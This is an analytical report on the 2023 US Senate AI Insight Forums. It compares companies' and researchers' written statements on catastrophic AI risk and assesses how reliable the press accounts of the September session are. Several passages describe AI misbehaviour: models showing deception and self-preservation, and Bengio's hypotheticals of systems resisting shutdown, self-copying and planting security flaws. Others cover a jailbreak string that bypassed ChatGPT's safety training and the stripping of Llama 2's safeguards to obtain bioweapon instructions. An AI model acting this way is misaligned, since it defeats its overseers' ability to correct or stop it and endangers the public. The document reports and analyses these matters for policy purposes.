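- Tests for dangerous failures involve training small models to be deceptive on purpose, while they are too weak to do harm, and measuring how the tendency changes as models grow.
- Studies of societal impact measure what the systems can do and how people might misuse them.

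Kaplan's boldest technical claim was that process-oriented learning "may be the most promising path" to safe systems at and somewhat beyond human level. If a developer trains a system to run a business and rewards it only for profit, it may learn to cheat customers or falsify the accounts. In process-oriented learning, the developer instead rewards each step that a human reviewer would approve of, so the system has less to gain from cheating. Kaplan did not include this explanation. He also did not promise that Anthropic would train its products this way, but said that it wanted to learn the method's limits and what happens when developers mix the two kinds of training.

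The firmest commitment in the statement concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. The more catastrophic the harm a model could cause, the stricter the security and proof of safety Anthropic requires of itself. If its models grow more powerful faster than it can meet these standards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Kaplan hoped other companies would adopt similar rules, so that each would have to solve its safety problems before it could build its next system.

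This is a real commitment, and more specific than anything in Zuckerberg's remarks. But Anthropic wrote the rules, and Kaplan didn't describe any outsider who would judge whether it was following them or stop it from changing them. "Implicitly" is an odd word for the policy's most important duty, because a company that seriously expected to stop training would normally say plainly what would make it stop and who would give the order.

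### OpenAI's statement for the same forum

OpenAI sent Aleksander Mądry, head of its Preparedness team. His *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) is less than half as long as Kaplan's and begins with *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing gradually more powerful systems and learning from how people use and misuse them. He thought this also gave society time to prepare.

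Learning from experience works well when the early accidents are small, but poorly for engineered pandemics, where the first accident may be catastrophic. Mądry's team was part of OpenAI's response to this problem. Its job was to measure and forecast such risks in advance, and he wanted to move the subject "beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements and data-driven predictions".

The team had started with four areas of catastrophic risk: individualised persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and model autonomy. A separate project looked for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet thought to track. Mądry did not define model autonomy, but he presumably meant a system's ability to pursue goals without people directing it.

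OpenAI was also writing a Preparedness Framework, a document describing how it would identify, track and protect against these risks. Mądry said it would involve regular tests and forecasts, reports by his team and "thresholds that trigger changes" to security, development and release. He did not specify any thresholds or say whether the changes could include stopping. An internal advisory body would bring together people from across the company to "inform safety decisions", but Mądry did not say who would make those decisions.

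Mądry closed by claiming that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A *fiduciary duty* is a legal obligation to put somebody else's interests before one's own, such as a trustee owes to a beneficiary, who can usually sue if the trustee breaches it. He cited no law or contract that created such a duty to humanity, and no person who could enforce it. The sentence therefore describes OpenAI's sense of its mission, and a senator should not have treated it as a legal safeguard.

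### How much of this anyone could check

The table sorts the main contents of the two companies' statements by the kind of claim each makes.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | Computing power for the largest models was growing tenfold a year; models have shown deception and self-preservation; the Responsible Scaling Policy came out in September 2023 | A Preparedness team exists and works on four risk areas; OpenAI made voluntary commitments in July 2023 |
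| Predictions | AI may have an unprecedented impact, potentially within a decade; there is room for much more growth | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could bring abundance; no dates |
| Commitments | An implied, temporary pause in training if safety procedures fall behind | Thresholds, forecasts, regular reports and an advisory body, all still in preparation |
| Opinions | Existing systems pose no imminent concern; safety research requires the most advanced models | Gradual release teaches developers about safety; OpenAI's first duty is to humanity |

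The factual claims are mostly safe ones about published research and the existence of teams and documents. The claims that mattered most for policy were opinions, or promises that could only be checked later. The most important exception is the reassurance about existing systems, an opinion that depends on test results Anthropic had and senators did not. Kaplan supplied none of those results. Clark had described this "information advantage" to the Security Council in July.

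Neither statement contains the phrase "loss of control" or the word "extinction". Kaplan came closer to describing loss of control when he explained the Responsible Scaling Policy. He counted among catastrophic risks the destruction a model might cause by acting on its own against its designers' wishes, but he did not add that people might be unable to stop it. Mądry's phrase "model autonomy" could mean the same thing, but a reader who did not already know the argument would not recognize it.

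Neither text gives a p(doom), a person's stated probability that advanced AI turns out disastrous for humanity, although Miller reported that Schumer opened the session by asking everyone for one. Neither Kaplan nor Mądry recommended any legislation, a striking omission given that the forums existed to help senators write laws. Kaplan offered Anthropic's policy as a "prototype" for possible regulation, and Mądry described only what OpenAI was doing. Clark had at least asked governments to invest in testing.

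### The researchers who wrote openly about losing control

Malo Bourgon is chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that had been studying the safety of smarter-than-human AI for two decades. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that if developers build such systems with anything like current knowledge, "a loss-of-control scenario will result". He wrote that developers train modern systems rather than designing their behaviour piece by piece. Training produces trillions of numbers that developers can't interpret, so they can't ensure that a system shares their goals. A more intelligent system with different goals would then harm people without any hostility, as people have harmed many other species. Bourgon considered human extinction the most likely outcome.

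He therefore proposed a federal office with the power to license the most advanced AI development, a registry of advanced chips, and an international coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. He named Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of a voluntary measure and argued that such measures could not withstand the "nigh-insurmountable financial incentive" to keep building. Kaplan, who attended the same forum, did not address this argument in his written statement.

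The copy of Bourgon's statement that the Senate posted, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), has a footnote about President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers to report the results of safety evaluations they ran, but left unclear whether they had to run any. Bourgon pointed out that requiring only the reports would reward companies for not testing, since a company that feared what a test might show could skip it.

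Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computer science, gave the most detailed account of how people might lose control of AI. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) describes three ways a system could come to have harmful goals. Someone could deliberately instruct it to preserve itself above all else. A developer could fail to instil the right goals, since nobody knows how to do this reliably; as evidence, Bengio cited a string of characters that made ChatGPT ignore its safety training when typed before a question. Finally, a system trained by reward could come to value the reward itself and take control from its operators to supply its own.

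Bengio wrote that a system with such goals would have reason to resist anyone who tried to shut it down. It might deceive people, copy itself around the world like a computer worm, or plant security flaws in financial and communication networks. He also described a slower process, in which organisations hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until little human oversight is left. He admitted there was a limit to how confident anyone could be about dangers that nobody had reproduced in a laboratory.

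Bengio's main proposal was that developers should have to prove a potentially catastrophic system safe before they fully train and deploy it, as a drug company must before it sells a medicine. He also wanted regulators to hold a secure off-switch, because the developer of a dangerous system might refuse to turn it off if it was earning too much money. He thought it undesirable for governments to carry the burden of testing the riskiest models for faults. Clark's proposal to the Security Council, that governments invest in evaluation, was close to that arrangement. Under Bengio's proposal, companies would carry the burden and would not be allowed to build a system if nobody could tell whether it was safe.

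Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the burden of proof in the same place. He saw the central difficulty as how people can permanently keep power over machines that will eventually be more powerful than they are. He compared a badly specified objective to the wish of King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for. He argued that language models are worse in this respect because developers train them to imitate people and don't know what objectives the models absorb.

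Russell proposed "red lines" that a developer would have to prove its system would not cross, including copying itself, breaking into other computers and defaming real people. If a system crossed one, a regulator would take it off the market. Applied strictly, the defamation rule would have removed the leading chatbots from sale, since his own statement lists defamation among the things language models were already doing. Russell may have intended this, but he didn't say so explicitly.

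A similar argument had reached the Senate six weeks earlier in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023), prepared for the second forum. Tegmark wrote as president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He divided AI into narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems and uncontrollable ones. He argued that the first two kinds could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had thought of, so Congress could refuse to license uncontrollable AI and lose very little.

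It is difficult to tell beforehand whether a system will be controllable. Tegmark defined uncontrollable systems as those that far exceed people at virtually all cognitive tasks, and classed systems that beat the best human minds in only some areas as controllable. A system that could hack and persuade better than anyone alive but was poor at other things would therefore count as controllable. Bengio thought even such partial abilities could cause a catastrophe.

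OpenAI and Anthropic left their own leaders' warnings about extinction out of their submissions, but two professors included them. Tegmark quoted Altman's remark of January 2023 that the bad outcome would be "lights out for all of us", and noted that Altman and Amodei had signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Russell quoted the same statement.

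### The participants who thought the danger exaggerated

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who heads the investment firm AI Fund, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Ng (2023) compared AI models to electric motors in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could drive a blender, a dangerous medical device or an armed drone, so governments regulate the devices. He therefore objected to rules based on how much computing power was used to train a model. He favoured strict rules for medical and other risky uses, more disclosure by companies with many users, and more money for agencies to estimate risks.

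Ng was also the only one of these writers to calculate a probability of extinction. He broke one scenario into three steps and estimated each over the next hundred years:

1. A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
2. Other leading systems fail to notice or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
3. It gains the means to kill everybody: less than 1 in 100.

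Multiplying these gives less than 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but believed the risk was vanishingly small.

The method is sound only if each probability takes account of the steps before it. If one leading system goes wrong because of a flaw in how everyone trains such systems, the others may well have the same flaw, and the second step becomes far more likely than 1 in 100. The result also depends heavily on the inputs. Someone who put the three steps at 10%, 50% and 10% would get 1 in 200, which is 50,000 times higher than Ng's result. Ng justified the low first figure by saying that existing systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. Bengio would reply that a system can know what people want without having that as its goal. Ng's arithmetic is useful mainly because it shows that the disagreement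 is about the first step.

Ng suspected that some warnings were self-serving. He wrote that large companies might exaggerate the danger to win licensing rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, and that non-profits might do it to raise money. Neither Kaplan nor Mądry asked for licences in writing. Of the statements for the eighth forum discussed here, only those from Bourgon, Bengio and Russell asked for licences or prior approval. The companies could still have lobbied for licences elsewhere, but their submissions to this session don't support Ng's suspicion.

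In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, listed "AI doomerism" first among the greatest technological risks of the period, followed by restrictions on open-source AI and the danger of falling behind China. He complained that people who predicted the end of humanity offered little or no data. He argued that open-source software is safer because so many people inspect it, and that heavy regulation would hand the future to a few large corporations.

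To support this, Casado wrongly claimed that the industry had solved a problem often raised by advocates of safety rules, that AI models are black boxes whose reasoning nobody can explain. He wrote that recent advances "have now solved this problem". Kaplan, whose company was working on it, called the problem very difficult in his statement and reported progress on a few mechanisms, such as copying and memorisation. Bourgon, Russell and Tegmark all wrote that researchers did not understand how these systems work. The error matters because, if the problem had been solved, inspectors could look inside a model for dangerous goals and much of the case for precaution would disappear. The senators' archive has the claim and its refutation in separate files, with no note connecting them.

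In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected mainly to language such as "God-like AI", arguing that it frames the question in a misleading and polarising way. Omaar compared it to newspaper suggestions that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison has a weakness, because several AI companies were openly trying to build the systems in question, whereas no physicist was trying to create a planet-destroying black hole.

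Omaar did not dismiss the risk, however, and argued that policymakers needed to understand the threat better because they could not know which experts were right. Omaar proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which would define AGI, develop tests for it and prepare a plan for when somebody achieved it. Companies would take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to the institute. Omaar left for later the question of what governments should do before AGI was achieved.

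The Canadian company Cohere, whose chief executive Aidan Gomez attended the second forum, made the sceptics' argument there. Its *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) describes Cohere as a developer of frontier models competing with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Cohere called existential fear a distraction, and perhaps "a convenient distraction for incumbents", from nearer problems such as bias, privacy and misinformation. It asked for government contracts to go to newer AI companies and for tax credits for businesses that buy from them. Cohere would have profited from both, so its own submission is open to the suspicion it directed at its larger rivals.

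### What the texts show about the sessions

Schumer's office introduced the texts as "the statements made at the forum" on both its December page, *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, and its October page, *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The December page omits Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University, and the October page omits Tegmark and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, all of whom the Roadmap lists.

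The description is misleading, because the participants wrote these texts beforehand. Bourgon's is dated 29 November, a week before the session. Kaplan and Omaar both cited web pages they had consulted on 28 November, and Cohere dated its submission two days before the October forum. Others helped with the drafting. Bourgon thanked MIRI staff and outside advisers, and Bengio thanked thirteen people for feedback. Kaplan and Mądry wrote mostly as "we", meaning their companies, and their colleagues almost certainly read the drafts.

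For some purposes the written statements are better evidence than a transcript would be. An executive can disown a careless remark, but Anthropic can hardly claim that it did not mean its description of its own policy. The statements are much weaker evidence of what senators heard. The eighth forum gave seventeen people two hours, about seven minutes each, and Kaplan's statement would take at least ten minutes to read aloud. If he used it at all, he must have left some of it out, and nothing in the file shows whether he mentioned the pause in training. Mądry's text is short enough to read in full and is worded like a speech, with phrases such as "Today, I would like to share", but he may not have delivered it as written.

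Participants also made points in the room that they had not put in writing. When Bourgon posted his statement online, he added that one of his central points in the discussion had been that upcoming general AI systems are different, and that "the same playbook we've used for the last fifty years" would not work for them. That phrase is not in the statement. *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (Venkatasubramanian, 2023) may be close to what he told the senators, since its heading reads "Remarks delivered by". But he was a university professor, and neither Kaplan's nor Mądry's statement has a heading like it.

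## The September 2023 forum as told by press remarks and leaks

Participants in the later forums at least left drafts. The senators linked no statements from the first forum, on 13 September 2023, so its story has to come from what people told reporters and from a few texts that companies released. These items vary a good deal in quality, and four labels will sort them:

- *On record*: the speaker said it to reporters, often on camera. The words are fairly reliable, but the speaker chose them for the public and may have said something else inside.
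- *Prepared text*: the speaker's company released it. The words are exact, but nobody has confirmed that the speaker delivered them as written.
- *Named witness*: someone who was in the room described the session under their own name. Others can question the witness, who may still misremember or have an interest in the story.
- *Anonymous leak*: a reporter cites someone in the room without naming them. Readers can't judge this person's motives, or tell whether two newspapers spoke to the same one.

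Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choosing, and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion, according to AP's evening report, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Twenty-two speeches of that length would take a little over an hour, but the news site Raw Story reported that Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado sat through more than two hours of them, so some speakers probably ran well over.

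The coverage is lopsided, with far more made public about Musk than about Clark. *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*, a commentary from the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, noted that the first reports and leaks focused on the famous names.

### Musk on civilisation and referees

The best-known phrase from the forum is "civilizational risk", and the best evidence that Musk used it inside comes from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican. Consulting her notes outside the room, Lummis told Raw Story that Musk had warned of a "civilization risk", a term she had not heard before. She also read out a sentence in which he called AI a double-edged sword whose good side people should nurture. Nightingale's *Elon Musk warns AI poses 'civilizational risk' to society* relays an NBC News report in which Lummis says "civilizational" and calls the comment "a very 60,000-foot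 level remark", meaning a very general one.

Lummis is a good witness because she gave her name, had taken notes, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the comment. But neither version covers how AI would endanger civilisation or how likely Musk thought that was. Engadget's *AI tech leaders make all the right noises* reports that Musk used the phrase with reporters outside, and he may well have said it in both places.

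A Bloomberg report, *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023), gives more detail from one anonymous person in the room. According to that person, Musk spoke off the cuff and told senators to worry about "deeper AI", not self-driving cars. He described data centres big enough to see from space, with a level of intelligence that is hard to comprehend today. He also said he had raised the risks of superintelligence with senior officials in China.

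Musk probably meant systems with much greater and more general intelligence when he said "deeper AI." Edgerton took the phrase as an apparent reference to deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, but that is unlikely because self-driving cars use deep learning too. Distinguishing "deeper AI" from self-driving cars suited Musk because he runs Tesla, whose Autopilot software had come under scrutiny after some drivers died.

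Kang's New York Times article, *In show of force, Silicon Valley titans pledge ‘getting this right’*, reports that Musk told the room, "If someone takes us out as a civilization, all bets are off." The source is again one unnamed person. Kang adds that Musk said he had warned the Chinese authorities about exceptionally smart AI, telling them that "the Communist Party will no longer be in charge of China." This comes closest to a warning about loss of control of all the executives' leaked remarks that day.

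The leaks support each other in places. The double-edged sword appears in both Edgerton's story and Lummis's notes, and both Edgerton and Kang report the conversations in China. But Edgerton and Kang may have had the same informant, in which case their reports count as a single source.

Musk was blunter on camera. Mediaite's *‘Is AI Going To Kill Us All?!’* (2023) recounts that as he left, Hillary Vaughn of Fox Business shouted a question about whether AI was going to kill us all, and he answered, "I hope not." He then put the chance "above zero" but low, and talked about the fragility of human civilisation. He gave no number for his p(doom), and "above zero" covers both 1 in 20 and the estimate of less than 1 in 10 million in Andrew Ng's written statement for the eighth forum.

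Accounts also differ on the regulator that Musk wanted. Engadget reported that he wanted a federal Department of AI that would work like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the words that Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’* quotes, he was making a prediction: an independent agency "similar to the FAA or FCC is likely at some point". (The FCC regulates broadcasting and telecommunications.)

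Musk's actual request was vaguer. Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023) quotes him as saying that AI, like a sports game, needs a referee, so that companies act safely and in the public interest. In *Musk Calls for AI 'Regulatory Structure,' Warns Congress of Risk*, Edgerton and Wasson (2023) report that he asked for oversight of anything that may endanger the public.

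He also told Fox Business and other reporters that Congress was "not yet" ready to regulate. He said a group should first gather insight, then somebody should propose rules, industry would object, and a consensus would eventually become law. A company that wanted no binding rules for several years could have endorsed this process.

Even these public quotations are unreliable in their details. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) quotes Musk telling reporters that the meeting "may go down in history as very important to the future of ...". Jalonick and O'Brien print "might" instead of "may" and "for the future" instead of "to the future", while Engadget prints "could" and omits "very". Three other outlets printed three more versions. Musk may have said it more than once, and the meaning is the same in every version. But if reporters can't agree on a sentence spoken into their microphones, the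 exact wording of a remark that an unnamed person remembered from inside the meeting can't be relied on.

### What got out about the other executives

Speaking to reporters outside, Schumer twice referred to "doomsday scenarios" that people had raised in the room, according to *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, the transcript his office released. He did not say who had raised them.

In AP's midday report, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) wrote that Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had raised existential risks. They attributed this to one attendee, who withheld their name because of the forum's rules. Jalonick and O'Brien's evening report instead cited "attendees who spoke about it". Other guests may have confirmed the claim during the afternoon, or somebody may have loosened the wording.

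Neither story reports anything Schmidt said. The only other remark that reached the press came second-hand from Schumer, who told Axios that even Schmidt "said he doesn't understand the algorithms". Schumer cited this as evidence that the subject was difficult. Schmidt may have meant that nobody can explain how modern AI systems reach their answers, which is one of the main arguments for precaution, but Schumer's retelling is too short to tell.

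Before the meeting, Altman told reporters that the moment was urgent and in some ways unprecedented, and that "we really need the government to lead," according to Nightingale. Afterwards he told them, "We all share the same incentives of getting this right," Kang reported. Four months earlier he had signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. No report discussed here records him repeating that warning on 13 September, inside or outside the forum, although he stayed for the afternoon session, according to a CNBC story on NBC Bay Area's website.

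That second remark is also doubtful, because although the companies share an interest in avoiding a disaster, each gains by releasing a better system before its rivals do.

According to NBC Bay Area, Google's Sundar Pichai brought a prepared text proposing that Congress support innovation through research money and immigration law, use more AI in government, apply AI to big problems such as detecting cancer, and help workers through the transition. None of the four points concerns catastrophic risk. Outside, Pichai declined to give Jalonick and O'Brien specifics but agreed that government should help with both innovation and "the right safeguards".

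Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, is the only executive whose position at the forum is supported by two kinds of evidence. An IBM spokesperson gave reporters a preview of his remarks, which Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023) quotes: "We should not create a licensing regime for AI." Krishna planned to argue that licences would favour large, well-funded companies. AP's anonymous attendee then reported that he had opposed licensing. The preview and the leak are much stronger together than either alone, because the preview gives his planned wording and the leak confirms that he made the point.

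Bill Gates talked about feeding the hungry, according to Schumer. Attendees also told Kang that Gates and Jack Clark had raised concerns that open-source AI could lead to security risks. These reports attribute nothing else to Clark, whose full speech to the Security Council is public.

The only detail that got out about Satya Nadella of Microsoft was that he sat next to Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Jalonick and O'Brien noted in their midday story that Microsoft had endorsed licensing, so Nadella and Krishna probably disagreed, but no one reported an argument between them.

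### The exchange between Harris and Zuckerberg

The sharpest disagreement to leak was over Meta's open models. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology, said his team had removed the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2. He said the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that anyone could find that information on the internet. The Washington Post reported the exchange, citing two people who spoke anonymously because the meeting was closed. The Press Herald reprinted the story.

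Harris's side of the exchange is better documented than Zuckerberg's. In a statement to the Post, Harris said that by releasing the model, Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'" He and Aza Raskin, who also attended the forum, discussed it on their podcast five days later. The Center for Humane Technology's episode page, *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), describes them recounting how it felt to criticise Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. Meta declined to comment to the Post, so the only sources for Zuckerberg's answer are anonymous.

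SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could 'kill us all'* (2023) reports that Harris's organisation coaxed the answer out of Llama 2, whereas the Post reports that it removed the model's controls. Users can sometimes coax a closed model into misbehaving too, and its developer can respond by changing it. Only someone who has a copy of a model can permanently remove its controls, so only the Post's version is an objection to open release in particular. SiliconANGLE also reports that Zuckerberg conceded that open models carry some risk and insisted that Meta was working hard to make them safe.

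Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims* presents the story as a triumph for Zuckerberg. It summarises a later Politico report, in which an anonymous official said that Harris's point "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". Benzinga adds that Zuckerberg found the same information with a Google search and that the audience burst out laughing. In the Post's account, he said only that people *could* find it. The Post is the better source, because Benzinga produced its piece partly with an AI tool and mistakenly calls the forum a hearing.

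Both men could have been right, since Harris was arguing that Meta's safeguards do not survive release and Zuckerberg was arguing that this particular failure did little harm. Zuckerberg's point depends on whether the instructions were correct and whether Llama 2 helped a would-be attacker more than a search engine does. No account mentions anyone in the room asking either question. His answer also gets weaker as models improve, because a system that can explain a procedure and correct mistakes is more useful than a web page.

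Zuckerberg's prepared remarks contain a partial answer to Harris. Besides red-teaming, he planned to mention that Meta worked with cloud providers to add filters to the versions "most people will actually use". But an attacker can download the model and run it without the filters. He also planned to tell senators that Meta's leaders were "not zealots" about openness and did not open-source everything.

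It is uncertain how much of this Zuckerberg said aloud. The text is about 700 words long and would take more than four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but he had only three minutes. Kang nevertheless quotes a sentence from it, on how open source "democratizes access", as something Zuckerberg said. The Hill's *Tech CEOs, senators talk risks of AI, need for ‘safeguards’* (2023) does the same with another passage, although it explains that company spokespeople had released the text. The Post more carefully labelled its quotation as prepared remarks.

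Altman took a middle position on the record. He told the Post that some things were "totally fine open source and great", but that there might be some in future that companies would not want to release that way, and that companies would need to evaluate models as they went. Each position matched the speaker's business, since Meta gave its models away while OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to theirs. That doesn't make any of them wrong, but a senator would have had good reason to want an outside opinion on Llama 2. Harris was not neutral either, because he had campaigned against Meta's products for years.

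### What Raji, Chowdhury and other guests recounted

Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies AI auditing, gave the most informative account by a named participant. She told the Post that she had tried to counter the idea that AI's risks come from the technology working too well, in ways that its makers find hard to control. She wanted senators to look at systems that work badly now, especially for people poorly represented in the training data. She gave the example that GPT-4's good results on the American medical school entrance exam did not make it fit for medical use.

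This is indirect evidence about the executives. Raji would hardly have pushed back against talk of uncontrollable AI if there had been none. She had no reason to exaggerate how much there was, since she thought it a distraction, but she did not say who had raised the subject.

Raji also confronted Musk about self-driving cars and raised Tesla's Autopilot, according to a person in the room cited by Kang. Kang reports that Musk did not respond. Engadget, relaying a Bloomberg story, reported that Musk got "into it" with Raji "for appearing to downplay concerns" about such cars, which makes it sound as if he had attacked her.

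Engadget probably misread its source. Musk had told senators not to worry about self-driving cars, while Raji doubted their safety, so the words "appearing to downplay" describe Musk much better than Raji. If Bloomberg meant that Raji had criticised Musk, its story is consistent with Kang's about who challenged whom.

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, mostly described the seating. She called the forum "probably the worst wedding to try to do seating for" and noted that Musk and Zuckerberg, who had been talking online about fighting each other in a cage match, sat at opposite ends of the table and did not interact. The Post also reported the seating, and Musk told reporters, including Edgerton and Wasson, that he had not spoken directly to Zuckerberg. As a result, the fact that the two did not speak to each other is better documented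 than almost anything either of them said to the senators.

Miller lists a few more public accounts. Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, discussed the forum on CNN, and Harris and Raskin discussed it on a Politico podcast and on their own. Harris told the Post that he was hopeful and that lawmakers had been willing to "tear up the playbook". But in *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*, Fox Business reported that he warned in an interview on the sidelines of the forum that AI could threaten humanity's existence if it continued on its current path.

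None of these guests ran an AI company. The executives were best placed to say what they had told the senators, but most gave reporters only a general sentence or two. Communications Daily reported that Zuckerberg and Pichai took no questions as they left the Capitol.

### Schumer's show of hands

In his main announcement afterwards, Schumer said that he had asked the whole room "is government needed to play a role in regulating AI" and that all the hands went up, although the guests' views were diverse. He took this as a message that Congress had to try to act. Some companies had promised to restrain themselves, he explained, but others would not and would drag the rest down to the lowest common denominator.

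Two other senators backed him up. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said that everyone on the panel had raised a hand, and Cory Booker of New Jersey said that everybody on it believed government had a regulatory role, according to Michigan Public. But Musk told Fox Business and other reporters, "I believe almost everyone did."

Musk may have been careful, since a person sitting in a row of 22 can't see every hand. Or one or two guests may have kept their hands down. If so, it would be useful to know who. There was no count, and the senators have released no video.

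The wording is also uncertain. Axios has Schumer asking, "does government need to play a role in regulating AI?", which means the same thing. SiliconANGLE quotes him as telling The Wall Street Journal that no one had "backed off in saying we need government involvement". At a press conference the next day, Schumer described an early consensus that government should play some role in the technology's development, according to News From The States' *U.S. Senate to examine AI’s wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say*. A government could be involved in developing the technology without regulating companies, for example by only paying for research.

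Schumer was imprecise with other figures too. On the day of the forum he said "over 60" senators had attended, and the next day he said about 70. Nothing suggests he invented the show of hands, but he was building support for a law, and his retellings are the main record of the question.

Even if the vote was unanimous and the question was the one in Schumer's transcript, a guest who raised a hand committed to very little. American law already applied to AI in areas such as consumer protection and discrimination, so government was playing a role in regulating it. A guest could honestly agree while wanting only a ban on faked election videos, or voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Microsoft, which supported licences, and Krishna, who opposed them, could both vote yes. Any of the executives could lobby against every AI bill in Congress without contradicting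 the vote.

It was also an easy question to agree with, since a company would have lost goodwill by saying no and nothing by saying yes. Executives were answering in front of more than 60 senators, and 15 AI companies had accepted the White House's voluntary commitments, eight of them the day before. The Republican senator Josh Hawley, who refused to attend, told Communications Daily that executives support regulation as a concept but balk at specific proposals.

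Accounts of the discussion support Hawley, at least on how little the guests agreed about. Schumer told reporters that people had suggested licensing, testing and other methods but that "no consensus emerged yet", Engadget reported. Guests disagreed over whether to create a new agency or use existing ones. The points of agreement were broad. AP's anonymous attendee reported wide support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems, and attendees told the Post there was some consensus on an international agency resembling the nuclear regulators.

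Schumer could have learned more by asking for a show of hands on whether a company should need a licence before it trains its most powerful models, or whether it should have to publish its safety tests. Some participants would not have raised their hands, and senators would have seen who they were.

The unrecorded vote still had some effect. Miller reports that Schumer opened the second forum by reminding a new set of guests about it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who attended that session, said the vote had established a baseline, so the discussion could turn to what government should do and how.

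### Claims about catastrophic risk, by speaker

The table lists the remarks on catastrophic risk that these reports attribute to each executive, including related remarks about open models. "Inside" means the executive reportedly made the remark in the closed session.

| Executive | Claim | Where | How well sourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | The chance that AI kills everyone is low but "above zero" | Outside | Strong: on camera, in answer to a reporter |
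| Elon Musk | AI poses a "civilizational risk" | Inside, and perhaps outside too | Good: a named senator, Lummis, who had taken notes |
| Elon Musk | "If someone takes us out as a civilization, all bets are off" | Inside | Weak: one anonymous person, in Kang |
| Elon Musk | Exceptionally smart AI would end Communist Party rule in China | Inside, recounting an earlier conversation | Weak: Kang names no witness, though Edgerton also reports the talks in China |
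| Elon Musk | Giant data centres may house an intelligence that is hard to comprehend | Inside | Weak: one anonymous person, in Edgerton |
| Eric Schmidt | AI poses existential risks; no wording reported | Inside | Weak: one anonymous attendee at midday, "attendees" by evening |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta would reconsider open release if systems came close to superintelligence | Written for the session | Exact wording in Meta's prepared text; delivery unconfirmed |
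| Mark Zuckerberg | Anyone can already find the biological weapons information on the internet | Inside | Fair: two anonymous people; Meta declined to comment |
| Bill Gates | Open-source AI could lead to security risks | Inside | Weak: unnamed attendees, in Kang |
| Jack Clark | Open-source AI could lead to security risks | Inside | Weak: the same unnamed attendees |
| Sam Altman | Companies may not want to make some future models open source | Outside | Strong: on record to reporters |
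| Sundar Pichai | None reported | | Prepared text and a remark outside, both on other subjects |
| Arvind Krishna | None reported | | Previewed remarks and a leak, both on licensing |
| Satya Nadella | None reported | | No remarks reported |

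## What participants and organisers reported from the later forums

Most of the executives' warnings on 13 September reached the public through anonymous leaks. Guests at the later forums were more willing to describe the discussions under their own names, and Schumer's office posted some of his opening and closing remarks. Readers can therefore compare the organisers' accounts with what participants remembered. Extreme risk came up on 24 October, at a session about innovation, and was the subject of the 6 December session.

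### Tegmark's complaint about the October forum

The day after the second forum, Henshall (2023) reported in TIME that Max Tegmark had tried to raise the "crazy, reckless race toward superintelligence" and that another attendee had shut him down. Tegmark compared the attitude to climate denial. He said he felt as if he were in *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians and television hosts make light of a comet that is about to destroy the Earth.

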